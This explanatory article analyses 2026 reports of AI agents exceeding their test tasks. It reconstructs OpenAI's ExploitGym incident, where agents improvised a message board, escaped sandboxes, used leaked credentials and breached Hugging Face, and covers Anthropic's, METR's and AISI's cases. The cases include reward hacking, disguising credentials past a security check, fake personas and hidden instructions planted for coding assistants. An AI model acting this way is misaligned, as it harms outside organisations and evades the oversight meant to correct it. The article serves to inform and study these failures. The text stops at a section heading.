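# AI developers' reports of models exceeding their tasks and coordinating in tests, and how much weight those reports deserve

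## How AI agents are tested, and what counts as exceeding a task or coordinating

An AI agent is a language model that runs with tools, such as a command line or a web browser, so it can act on a computer as well as answer questions. Developers train and test these models by setting them tasks, thousands at a time. In 2026 several developers and some outside evaluators published accounts of agents that, in training or testing, did things nobody had asked them to do. In the fullest of these accounts, the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reported that agents taking a cybersecurity test had unexpectedly begun exchanging messages, reached the internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

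To judge accounts like this one, readers need some knowledge of how the tests work. They also need to read the wording carefully, because "the agents broke the rules" and "the agents worked together" can each describe several quite different events.

### How a developer trains and tests agents

A run is one agent's attempt at one task, from its instructions to its final submission. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the system on which the Chinese company DeepSeek trains its models, and divides training into a loop of three steps. The model first attempts a task by reading files, running commands and looking at the results. A program then scores the attempt, for instance by counting how many software tests now pass. Finally, the training algorithm adjusts the model's internal parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Testing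 works in much the same way, except that the developer uses the score only as a measurement and doesn't change the parameters. Because training and testing look so alike to the agent, a habit that raised its scores in training can easily turn up in a test.

The scorer is the program that decides whether a run has passed. *Sandman* (2026), a paper on infrastructure for training coding agents, describes a typical arrangement. When the agent stops work, the training system applies the agent's code changes to a clean copy of the code, in an environment the agent has never had access to, and runs tests there. The tests produce the reward, and no human looks at the result. *Sandman* covers 122 such training runs, each containing a great many attempts.

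Each attempt takes place in a sandbox, a closed computing environment that should keep the agent away from other systems and other agents. The coding set-up in *LEGO-RL* (2026) uses a new sandbox for each attempt. At DeepSeek, a single job may request up to 32,000 sandboxes, and Huang and colleagues report a peak of about 380,000 running at once. The design requirements in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source models, include batches of at least 10,000 attempts.

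Developers need the repetition because the same model does different things on different tries. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, explains that an agent with a 75% chance of passing a task has only about a 42% chance of passing it three times in a row. Something an agent does once in a thousand runs would appear about thirty times in 32,000 runs, so a statement that "dozens of agents" did something alarming means little until the reader knows the total number of runs.

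Sandboxes usually have gaps, because agents need things from outside to do their work. OpenAI gave each run its own environment but let agents install software from an internal package store that many runs shared. Gaps can also open over time. Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage on some internal tests by reading the code history left by earlier attempts. No agent had sent another a message, but those runs were no longer independent, and their scores no longer measured quite what the testers wanted.

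### Tests with the safeguards off

The OpenAI agents were taking ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test in which an agent must break into a target program through one specified flaw. OpenAI runs the test without its classifiers, the automatic filters that stop customers from using its models for dangerous hacking. With the filters on, the model would score low because its attempt was blocked, and OpenAI would learn nothing about what the model could do for someone who got around them.

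The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a trusted testing partner of the developers and does the same. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026 after one of its own tests went wrong, explains that the institute wants to know what a capable human attacker could achieve, which is why it had also given the agents open internet access.

A customer's version of a model typically comes with filters and a system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the developer. Some products add a second model that reviews risky actions before they happen. OpenAI writes that the agents in its July test had none of these production safeguards. Removing the filters makes sense because they would spoil the measurement. The argument seems weaker for a system prompt that tells an agent to stay within bounds, because an agent could follow that instruction and still show all its skill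 on the target.

A test of this kind shows what a model can do when very little holds it back, but not necessarily how a product behaves, and AISI stresses that the configurations it tested are not for sale. The results still matter, because one of the models in both the OpenAI and the AISI incidents, GPT-5.6 Sol, is also a public product. Switching off a filter also only removes an obstacle, and does not explain why the agent tried to take that course.

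### Passing by the wrong route

Suppose an agent has to repair a faulty program, and the scorer runs a set of checks on the result. The agent can pass by fixing the fault, or by disabling the checks and leaving the fault in place. Disabling the checks is reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by a route the designers did not intend. Hamin and Edelman, writing in 2025 for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found instances of it when they searched the center's stored records. In at least 0.2% of the records from one popular coding test, an agent passed by disabling checks. In at least 4.8% of those from an internal cybersecurity test, an agent passed by crashing the target instead of breaking in as intended. They call such cases grader gaming and distinguish them from solution contamination, where the agent finds the answer somewhere, such as in a walkthrough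 on the internet.

Test designers cannot easily close off these routes. Anthropic advises them to grade what an agent produced, not the steps it took, because agents regularly find valid methods that nobody foresaw. Huang and colleagues, who observed agents searching for leftover answers, conclude that checking the final output cannot reliably show whether an agent solved the task as intended. Both points are correct, so grading an agent's steps can catch unintended shortcuts but may also penalize valid methods.

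An out-of-scope action is one that the task did not call for and that its instructions or environment should have ruled out. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating similarly, as going outside the task's scope, or breaking an explicit rule, to reach a goal by a shortcut the task should not permit. AISI adds that the label does not necessarily imply an intent to deceive.

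Disabling the checks is both reward hacking and out of scope, but many cases are harder to classify. Anthropic reports that in a flight-booking test, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result, and the scorer marked it as a failure. Few people would call that misconduct. At DeepSeek, an agent crashed a machine by running too broad a file search, which did damage but wasn't cheating. Sometimes the test itself is flawed. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that some of its tasks told agents to reach a certain score while the scorer required them to exceed it, so models that followed the instruction lost marks to models that ignored it.

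Test makers also mistakenly set tasks that nobody can solve in the intended way. An agent that keeps trying on such a task has only unintended routes left. To judge a report that an agent exceeded its task, a reader therefore needs to know what the instructions were and whether anyone could have passed by following them.

### The two records that investigators read

Almost everything in these reports comes from two kinds of text, the transcript and the chain of thought. The transcript is the stored record of a run. It contains the commands the agent issued, what the tools returned and whatever else the agent wrote. The chain of thought is the text a model writes while reasoning, before it acts or answers. Developers may or may not keep it with the transcript.

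A transcript is good evidence of what an agent did but weaker evidence of the result, so careful testers check the result directly. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that says at the end that it has booked a flight when the airline's database contains no reservation.

The chain of thought matters because the same action can have different explanations. An agent that opens a forbidden file may have been looking for the answers, or it may have been opening every file in a directory. AISI notes that the reasoning can sometimes show how a model understood its task and why it chose an approach, but models in its tests often cheated without mentioning it there. Outsiders also do not always see the reasoning, and AISI lacked full access to it for two OpenAI models in that study.

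### One agent, many agents, and agents together

Reports of multiple agents misbehaving tend to conflate four things that need different evidence. An invented example helps to separate them. Ten copies of one model sit the same exam in separate rooms. The rules forbid outside help, and a cupboard down the corridor contains the marking scheme.

If only one of ten copies of an agent acts outside its task, that copy's transcript is enough to establish that it did.

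Suppose ten copies of a model take the same test, and seven exceed the task in the same way. This is weaker evidence of coordination than it would be among human strangers, because the copies share the same training and instructions and may well have the same idea at the same point in the test. Similar wording or timing cannot rule out this kind of independent repetition, since copies would produce both anyway. A useful check is to run one copy alone many times. If it exceeds the task in the same way in about seven runs out of ten, coordination isn't needed to explain the original result.

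Suppose the rooms also share a washroom, where copy 3 writes on the wall where the cupboard key hangs, and copy 6 reads the note and opens the cupboard. This looks like influence through messages. To establish it, an investigator has to show that copy 3 wrote the note first, that copy 6 read it, and that copy 6 was not already heading for the cupboard. Transcripts can usually settle the order of events and who read what, but it is harder to tell whether the note made a difference. It is decent evidence if copy 6's chain of thought turns from the exam question to the cupboard right after it reads the note. A better test is to repeat the exam without the note and see whether copy 6 still opens the cupboard.

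Influence between agents can be one-way and unintended, as when Claude read what earlier runs had left behind. AISI reports a more deliberate case, in which one agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing accounts it had set up. Later agents found and used them. AISI calls this collaboration. Reusing what another agent left behind shows influence, but it does not by itself show that the agents divided up any work.

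For a division of labour, the messages on the washroom wall would have to form a plan. For example, Copy 1 will look for the key, Copy 2 will work out how the examiner marks the papers, and Copy 8 will hand in a deliberately bad paper so that the others can learn what happens to it. The evidence would be jobs that one copy proposes and another accepts, work that differs between rooms and fits together, and results that the copies report back and use. A list of jobs that nobody took up would be weak evidence.

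Copy 8's behaviour is the most informative of the ten. An agent that only wants to pass has no obvious reason to spoil its own paper, so neither independent repetition nor a useful tip on a wall explains this behaviour very well. If copy 8 had already given up on passing, it sacrificed less, and the inference is weaker. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) traced messages in the OpenAI case to the agents that wrote and read them, and report behaviour of this sort in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

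From here on, coordination means that agents adjust their actions in response to one another through messages, shared work or assigned roles. It includes both influence and division of labour. Coordination is not improper in itself, and OpenAI trains its models to split up work through a collaboration tool. In July, however, the agents had separate tasks and used a channel that the company had never provided for the purpose. Whether agents coordinated is a separate question from whether they were allowed to, and a report can be right about one and wrong about the other.

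### Who writes the reports

A developer usually publishes a system card when it releases a model. The company's own staff write it, sometimes with a contribution from outside testers, and it describes many tests of that model. Odd behaviour in a test may get a few paragraphs.

After something goes wrong, the organisation whose test or systems were involved writes an incident report that reconstructs one chain of events in detail. OpenAI's technical report on Hugging Face is one example. AISI's report is another, although AISI is not a developer and was testing other organisations' models, including Anthropic's and OpenAI's.

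In an outside evaluation, people who did not build the model examine its behaviour. Wijk and colleagues, two of them from METR and one from Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI's offices with transcripts that the company supplied. They published on the same day as OpenAI. Their report ran to 91 pages and OpenAI's to 37, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Two other outside evaluations, AISI's study of cheating and Hamin and Edelman's search of old records, count how often a behaviour occurs over many runs, which an account of one incident cannot do.

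Some findings appear in none of these places. In an engineering paper that also includes measurements of memory use and disk traffic, DeepSeek reports that its agents searched for leftover answers, and treats this as another problem for the infrastructure team to fix.

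## What OpenAI's agents did between May and July 2026

Most of what outsiders know about the case comes from the two reports of 26 August. OpenAI's report covers events from the spring to the end of July. Wijk and colleagues looked closely only at 7 to 13 July, the week of the attack, and saw a single transcript from before 6 July, so what is known about May and June depends almost entirely on OpenAI's own account. Hugging Face also published a timeline of the week of the attack on 27 July. It is a useful check but not fully independent, because OpenAI contributed to it, according to Forlini (2026) in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. Clock times here are in UTC.

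### Notes in a package store

On 8 May an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which it couldn't reach because it had no internet access. OpenAI says it had not intended to set an impossible task. The agent kept trying for a long time. The shared package store was one of the few things it could access, so it tried to reach the internet through that. The attempt failed but left a file behind. Other agents had written to the store before, and OpenAI's list of key events dates the first file to 20 April.

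On 12 May another agent needed a protein database file that it could not reach. It reasoned that an agent in another sandbox might have the file, and it left a note in the store: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" From the next day, other agents exploring the store found notes like this one and added their own, and over time the notes became a message board. OpenAI had given the agents a shared login for fetching software that also let them leave files for one another, so they did not have to break into anything to use the board.

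The agents' requests for a missing file were fairly harmless, but by 26 May agents had also exploited a flaw in the store to reach the open internet, relying partly on information from the board. On the same day, in an unrelated training job that allowed some web access, agents found six Hugging Face access tokens exposed on the internet and used them to create a repository on the site. OpenAI has no evidence linking this to the July attack, but its agents were using strangers' credentials on the site more than six weeks before they broke into Hugging Face's servers.

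The board continued to exist after the training runs in which it began had ended. On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator control of the store, and over the following week they used the board to share commands, results and credentials. This is the only early episode that outsiders have partly checked. Wijk and colleagues read the transcript of the first agent believed to have gained that control. In it, the agent finds the board and says that agents with different tasks are using it to help one another.

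A day later, on 27 June, a security monitoring tool alerted OpenAI that something was probing its research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that the agents were using the store as an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. The run continued for another week, until the volume of agent activity knocked the store offline late on 4 July.

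### A clean store and a new message board

Responders investigating the outage on 5 July found an account that an agent had created for itself, along with other signs that agents had taken over the store. They took the store down that day and revoked the agents' credentials. Over 5 and 6 July, OpenAI removed the shared login from new jobs, blocked the routes it knew the agents had used, and reported the flaw to the software's maker. The replacement store came online early on 6 July. OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that the switch had erased every message on the old board. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July.

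So the agents that started that evening could not read anything their predecessors had written, but they still had a new message board running in about a day. OpenAI points out that its internal research model, which powered most of the agents on the new board, had gone through training during the weeks when the old board existed.

Wijk and colleagues write that OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of ExploitGym agents, on several models, some with budgets large enough to run for days. OpenAI withheld the exact number. The earliest runs that Wijk and colleagues examined began at about 21:00 on 7 July. According to OpenAI's list of events, an agent had reached a public web page by just after midnight.

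An agent that later called itself PHASEONE10841 started the main board. After many hours, it had concluded that the flaw it had to use could not get it into its target. It had also noticed that other agents were fetching software from the same store and that it could create folders there. At about 23:00 on 8 July, it used a folder name to ask any readers for an idea. A smaller board had been running elsewhere in the store for about five hours, but PHASEONE10841 did not know about it.

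OpenAI gives an earlier time for the first entry on the new board, 16:01. The seven-hour gap probably arises because OpenAI and the outside investigators define the first entry differently. Wijk and colleagues report that PHASEONE10841 discovered that it could create folders about seven hours before it thought of putting messages in their names, so OpenAI may be timing the agent's first folder and the outside investigators its first message.

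After that the board grew fast. Three hours after the request for help, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and after six hours 76 agents had posted 1,953. Wijk and colleagues count roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files by the end of 13 July. About 63,000 of these were short messages, and another 6,000 or so were files. The agents had to cut the files into hundreds or thousands of pieces to fit them into folder names, so the raw record contains about 1.2 million entries.

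These numbers are large, but if "tens of thousands" of agents launched means at least 20,000, no more than about 6% of them ever took part in the main board. The rest were running the same test at the same time, with access to the same store. It is remarkable how quickly a minority of agents organised once they had found each other, but the board is not evidence that the whole test population was conferring.

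### From the scorer to Hugging Face

In ExploitGym, an agent proves that it has broken into a target by submitting a "flag", a piece of secret text stored inside. Within hours, agents on the board worked out how to produce the flags without breaking in. They could have submitted these and passed. But they had wrongly concluded from the academic paper that introduced ExploitGym that the scorer would also read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained the flag another way. So they looked for information about how the scorer worked.

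That search brought them to Hugging Face. On the morning of 9 July, PHASEONE10841 noticed a restricted dataset on the site that held records of another model's runs on CyberGym, a test that shares many tasks with ExploitGym. It thought the records might be useful and asked on the board whether anyone had a Hugging Face login. Wijk and colleagues trace the hunt for credentials to this request.

Meanwhile, other agents had gained control of a program that a customer was running on Modal, a company that rents out computing power. This gave them easier access to the internet, and they later used it as a base for the attack. Modal's own systems were intact. Forlini reports that Hugging Face amended its timeline to clarify that the customer had left the program open to anyone.

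On the morning of 10 July, an agent with the handle 38148c found working Hugging Face credentials exposed online and posted them to the board. OpenAI counts 14 credentials, while Wijk and colleagues mention two. For the rest of that day, the agents' behaviour was part misuse and part ordinary form-filling. Some tried to open their own accounts, apparently without success. Others asked the owners of restricted datasets for access, and a few owners agreed.

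Until then, Hugging Face had been a side project on the message board. At about 04:40 on 11 July, the same agent made one of Hugging Face's servers disclose internal files, including credentials for the company's own systems. According to OpenAI's list of events, those credentials were on the board 26 minutes after the first disclosure. A second agent did the same and posted its version, and hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join in. At about 16:00, an agent called JAN183411 became the first to run its own commands on a Hugging Face server. By that afternoon, roughly 60% of the board's traffic concerned the attack.

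Wijk and colleagues put the number of participants at about 700. They found that over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack started joined quickly.

The figure of 700, however, includes agents that took part only briefly before moving on to something else, and many of those that stayed were repeating, sharing or building on what a few had achieved. OpenAI attributes the main chain of break-ins to one instance of its internal research model, while Wijk and colleagues credit the first disclosure of files and the first command on a server to two different agents. The two accounts differ slightly on how concentrated the work was, but both attribute the breakthroughs to a handful of agents.

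Hugging Face concluded that the agent was trying to steal the test's solutions, according to the summary of the company's timeline that the security writer Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, think that learning about the scorer was the stronger motive, since many of the agents were already sure that their tasks had no solution to steal.

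### What the agents reached

According to OpenAI, between 11 and 13 July its agents ran code on 41 of the production servers that process datasets for Hugging Face's users. They took full control of at least one underlying machine and gained administrator-level access to a cluster of others. They reached this wider control less than 13 hours after running their first command on a single server. They collected credentials for Hugging Face's internal network, cloud accounts, production database and staff messaging platform, and downloaded four private code repositories. On 13 July they also altered a private repository and proposed adding the change to the company's code, but nobody merged it and it never reached a live product.

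The agents took a much narrower range of customer material. According to the summary that Schneier quotes, they opened five customer datasets, whose names and files suggest a connection to ExploitGym or CyberGym, and read some operational records about search queries. This fits OpenAI's account, in which the largest single item is a private 731-megabyte CyberGym file. The agents temporarily stored some private material in public repositories while moving it.

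Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July before the company had finished its assessment, reported no sign of tampering with public models or datasets. Adrien Carreira, who worked on the later timeline, told Forlini that the agent issued every destructive command to the cloud systems in a mode that only simulates the result.

The agents held keys to a production database but took mostly test material, so they were evidently after something specific. That counts against the idea that they set out to do harm. Hugging Face still had to rebuild machines and replace credentials across its systems, and the agents had copied its source code. Forlini reports that OpenAI acknowledged in an update on 28 July that its models had got into four accounts on four outside services in total.

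Hugging Face's investigators recovered records of about 17,600 separate actions in the attack, dating from 02:28 on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July. Forlini notes that most of them failed. The count begins two days before OpenAI's date for the break-in because Hugging Face also retrieved logs from the agents' base on Modal, which cover their preparations. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, a forum post that quotes from the company's timeline, puts the agents' time inside Hugging Face's own infrastructure at roughly two and a half days, which agrees with OpenAI's dates of 11 to 13 July.

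The daily figures are a better check. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* lists 3,779 actions on 9 July, 1,135 on the 10th, 7,677 on the 11th, 3,892 on the 12th and 1,130 on the 13th. Messages on the agents' board also peaked on 11 July. Hugging Face worked from its platform logs and the logs on Modal, while Wijk and colleagues worked from OpenAI's package store and transcripts. Because these different records show the same busiest day, neither side is probably far wrong about how activity rose and fell during the attack.

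### The sudden stop on 12 July

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board, including JAN183411, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues had used an AI model to identify the attack's eleven most important coordinators, and all eleven were gone by early that day.

Nobody has publicly explained this, including OpenAI in its technical report. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process killed the runs. The agents were in two batches that started at different times, so it would be odd for them all to run out of budget together, and none of them had been discussing a shared deadline. But the investigators did not examine how the transcripts ended, so this is a guess. Nothing indicates that anyone at OpenAI was trying to stop the attack, which the company did not yet know about.

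The missing explanation leaves a gap in the account. Most of the important agents disappeared before they could submit an answer, so it is impossible to know what they would have submitted or whether they would have found the trick they were looking for.

Activity fell sharply after the mass exit, probably in part because the agents had found nothing at Hugging Face that showed how to fool the scorer. But OpenAI dates some of the most serious steps of the attack to the following day and a half, including the transfer of the 731-megabyte file into its own test environment on the afternoon of 12 July and the download of Hugging Face's source code in the first hour of 13 July. Hugging Face's count for 12 July is about half that of the day before, which is still a lot for the agents that remained.

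Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July and had Modal do the same on its side. In the transcripts, some agents noticed that their credentials had stopped working. One decided to wait until the service recovered, and another posted a message on the board to tell the others.

### Which models took part

Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95% of the agents involved in the attack were instances of an unreleased OpenAI research model, which they call HPIM, and about 5% were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol. They cannot rule out a small contribution from other models. OpenAI describes HPIM as similar in scale to Sol and trained for persistence and for working with other agents, among other things. Only a small number of staff used it, and the company did not plan to release it.

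Sol agents also took part. One independently ran code on a different Hugging Face server, but its attempts to get further access failed. Another copied rows from a private dataset into a public one. A third used a Hugging Face credential from the message board to read ten protected rows of a dataset for testing models.

The research model's 95% share of the attackers depends on how many runs OpenAI gave each model as well as on how each tended to behave, so it does not show that the research model was nineteen times as inclined to misbehave. A simple search for use of the main board found 1,196 transcripts, of which 122, or about 10%, came from Sol. That is twice Sol's estimated share of the attackers, which might mean that Sol agents on the board were somewhat less likely to join the attack, but the figures are approximate and the difference might mean nothing.

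### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. It described an autonomous system, apparently based on a set-up for security research, that had carried out thousands of actions from a swarm of short-lived sandboxes. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its own data.

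Meanwhile, on 19 July, OpenAI's agents broke out of their sandbox again and gained administrator control over parts of the company's own research infrastructure. Some of these agents ran on another unreleased model, from the same family as OpenAI's next release, Astra, and they got in using material that agents had left in the store the previous week. At 12:03 that day, a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual account activity. Responders linked it to ExploitGym and began shutting the test down at 17:37. OpenAI says that at first nothing connected the incident with Hugging Face.

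OpenAI connected its own incident to the attack on Hugging Face on 20 July. Its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account on an outside service, and they contacted Hugging Face so that it could cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to the attack, and that its investigation had also turned up the address of OpenAI's package store and the same outside account. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

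OpenAI announced its part in the attack on 21 July. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work involving that family of research models, but on 29 July it found and stopped one little-used version it had missed.

OpenAI discovered that its own agents were behind the break-ins at Hugging Face nine days after the first one. The alert that set off the investigation concerned the agents' activity inside OpenAI, which by OpenAI's account played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. Without that activity over the weekend, OpenAI might have found out later, or only from Hugging Face.

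### The warnings OpenAI had

OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of the early signals in its report could have led to a faster response. It doesn't say which ones, but its chronology has three obvious candidates.

Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, responders identified the board and let the evaluation continue. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the store, and two days later the company restarted its cyber tests.

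OpenAI writes that at the time of the July outage, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the board or what the communication between agents meant. But its on-call responders had described the store as an improvised message board nine days before the new one came online, and another team had seen the same behaviour a month earlier.

Stopping the run flagged in the June alert would not have been enough to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents that carried it out started later, on a store with no old messages in it. The repairs of 5 and 6 July were not enough either, because they dealt with a software flaw and a shared login, and the new board depended on neither. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents could post to it with the minimal permissions they needed to install packages. To prevent the attack, someone would have had to see the communication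 itself as the danger and close the shared store, or delay the tests until the agents could no longer reach one another.

OpenAI now makes the stronger claim that the system it has since deployed to monitor chains of thought would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly in their reasoning. But OpenAI is judging the monitor by an incident it already understands, and Wijk and colleagues' agreement with the company excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards from their investigation. The events of 27 June also show that an alert helps only if staff make the right decision in response. The tool worked that day, and the responders correctly identified what was happening. Under the new procedure, staff who cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm are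 expected to pause the activity.

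## Other reports, and how few of them describe coordination

Several other accounts from 2026 describe agents that strayed from their assigned tasks, and some of those agents broke into real organisations' systems. Nearly all the agents in these accounts worked alone. Among the main accounts, only OpenAI's report and AISI's August report describe agents that contacted one another without permission, and the contact AISI described was on a far smaller scale.

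### Forty-four incidents at four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, is the widest survey. It assesses the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use inside their own companies. The four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Agents escaped sandboxes, gave themselves more access than they should have had, made up results and tried to hide what they had done. An agent can do all of this without coordinating with others. The Decoder doesn't give the total number of runs, so readers can't tell whether 44 is a lot.

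METR's main conclusion does concern groups of agents. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running by themselves without human knowledge. This is a judgement about what the agents could have started, and it doesn't mean that METR found such a group.

### A persistent model at OpenAI

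On 20 July OpenAI described an internal model built to work on its own for very long periods. The company had announced about two months earlier that this model had disproved a conjecture in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a limited number of staff were using the model under monitoring when it began to misbehave in ways the company's tests had not caught, and that OpenAI then paused access.

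In one internal evaluation, the model was working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a real improvement. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, a workplace chat service, but the contest's instructions ask entrants to submit their work on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the contest's instructions. It spent an hour finding a way around the sandbox's restrictions on outside access, then posted its entry. Earlier models had given up at that point.

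The model had two conflicting instructions, which partly excuses its confusion about where to post but not its breaking through the sandbox, which was plainly consistent with OpenAI's instruction. In another case the model noticed that other systems had successful but private solutions to its problem, tried to get them, and disguised a credential to get past a security check.

OpenAI restored limited access after adding a monitor that reviews a whole session as it unfolds, whereas older controls judged one action at a time. When OpenAI replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI judged the remaining misses to be minor. In one of them, the model found that a resource it expected was missing and started looking through its user's other machines. It also tried unsuccessfully to enter other employees' machines.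 All of these examples involve one model pursuing one task.

The only contact between models appears in a footnote. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub entry, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it. One of the six came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which the company Prime Intellect was testing on the same contest. Opus read the OpenAI model's entry and built on it. This is a mild, one-way form of coordination. OpenAI's model was not allowed to publish the entry, but Opus was apparently free to read it.

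OpenAI published this post on the same day that it connected its own security incident with the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI later said that agents in its training runs had been leaving one another notes since May, but the post doesn't mention them. Someone who read only this post would have concluded that the company's problem was a persistent model working alone. The omission may be innocent, because the notes came from training runs and cybersecurity tests, and the post is mainly about internal use.

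### Four runs against the same company

OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to search its own old cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) reports the results. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found six in which Claude had broken into a real organisation's systems. It groups the six runs into three incidents, each involving a different model and a different organisation. Anthropic had managed to contact two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in.

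The tests used environments from Irregular, a company that builds security exercises for AI models. Claude's task was to break into a machine in a fictional scenario and retrieve a flag. Anthropic had told it in the prompt that everything was a simulation and that it had no internet access. But a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the internet connection open.

The break-ins are therefore hard to classify. They were out of scope in the sense that Anthropic had meant the environment to prevent them, but it had not limited where Claude could look for the flag. Anthropic regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (the models' tendency to act as their developers intend). That seems fair for the early part of each run, when Claude had little reason to doubt what Anthropic had told it, but it is less convincing for the runs in which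 Claude recognised that its target was real and continued.

In the incident with the most serious impact, the fictional company in a test had the same name as a real website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its simulated target, found the real company and attacked it. Each time, the model eventually recognised that the system was real but carried on. In two of the runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

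Anthropic describes no contact between the runs, and none is needed to explain the result, because copies of one model had run into the same obstacle and the same misleading name. The copies independently behaved so similarly that anyone who saw only the victim's records could have suspected four attackers working together.

In another incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, where it was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from it to get further into that company's infrastructure. Early in the run, Claude had reasoned that publishing the package would be unacceptable if the internet was real. It then convinced itself, on poor evidence, that it was still in a simulation. In the remaining incident, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke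 into one. It stopped on its own when it realised that the target was real and unconnected to the exercise.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. But Claude could only have attacked someone outside the test in runs with an open connection, and Anthropic doesn't say how many runs had one, so the rate among those runs may be higher. In November, *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), an academic comparison of that year's cases, counted four incidents at Anthropic, up from the earlier total of three.

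Agents have also gone beyond their tasks when nobody had asked them to hack anything. Lemieux and Abouzeid cite work by Cable and colleagues, who found that as early as March, agents doing ordinary data retrieval had probed public data providers for weaknesses when the normal route failed. *Emergent cyber behavior when AI agents become offensive threat actors*, a paper hosted by Irregular, offers a simple explanation. It suggests that an agent can take an instruction to handle problems creatively as permission to attack, and that an "access denied" message can prompt it to attack. Both would affect an agent that had never encountered another one.

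### One agent posing as several people

AISI's test is the closest comparison to OpenAI's, although most of what made the news from it was also the work of one agent. The institute ran seven models on two versions of a simulated network, 122 times in total. It reports that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of those runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took no unsanctioned actions in their combined 44 runs.

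These rates are less reliable than they look. AISI explains that the 19 actions came mainly from one sustained line of activity by one agent. Some agents also used what others had left behind, so the ten runs are not independent.

The most serious run lasted more than 30 hours, according to Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*. The agent could not find a way into the simulated network. It searched GitHub for names from the exercise, found an unrelated software project with a matching name, and followed activity around the project to another developer. It then tried to get malicious code into real software and invented people to vouch for its proposal. A human maintainer rejected the code.

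Several accounts that agree with one another can look like several agents to an outsider, and even an experienced reader can make this mistake. Willison, who recommends AISI's technical report, describes "a second agent pretending to have reviewed the code", but the passage he quotes from the report describes one agent that had created a second account. The agent also planted hidden instructions to trick other developers' AI coding assistants into running its code. These were messages from one model to others, but because they were meant to trick the assistants, they are not evidence of cooperation.

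In August AISI was unsure how far the agent had understood that it was dealing with real people. Its researchers returned to the question in November in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). They replayed the run from just before the agent submitted its code. During a long task, a model periodically condenses its work into a summary and continues from there. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to that summary, which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. Then they let Mythos 5 continue, with a program imitating the internet's responses. They also asked it directly about the maintainer.

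After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. But when it went back to the task, it kept attacking in every sample, even with all 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. They point out that such an instruction would normally appear in the prompt, where it might have more effect.

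These results count against the idea that the agent had made an honest mistake about who was real, since Mythos 5 could evidently reach the right answer when asked. Järviniemi and colleagues found a weaker form of the same gap between answers and actions in several other models. They also tested whether eight recent models, including Mythos 5, would attack unrelated people's software in the same way in 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios, and found that other models did so too. The study focuses on these attacks, not on how agents worked together in AISI's incident.

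### The agents that shared an account

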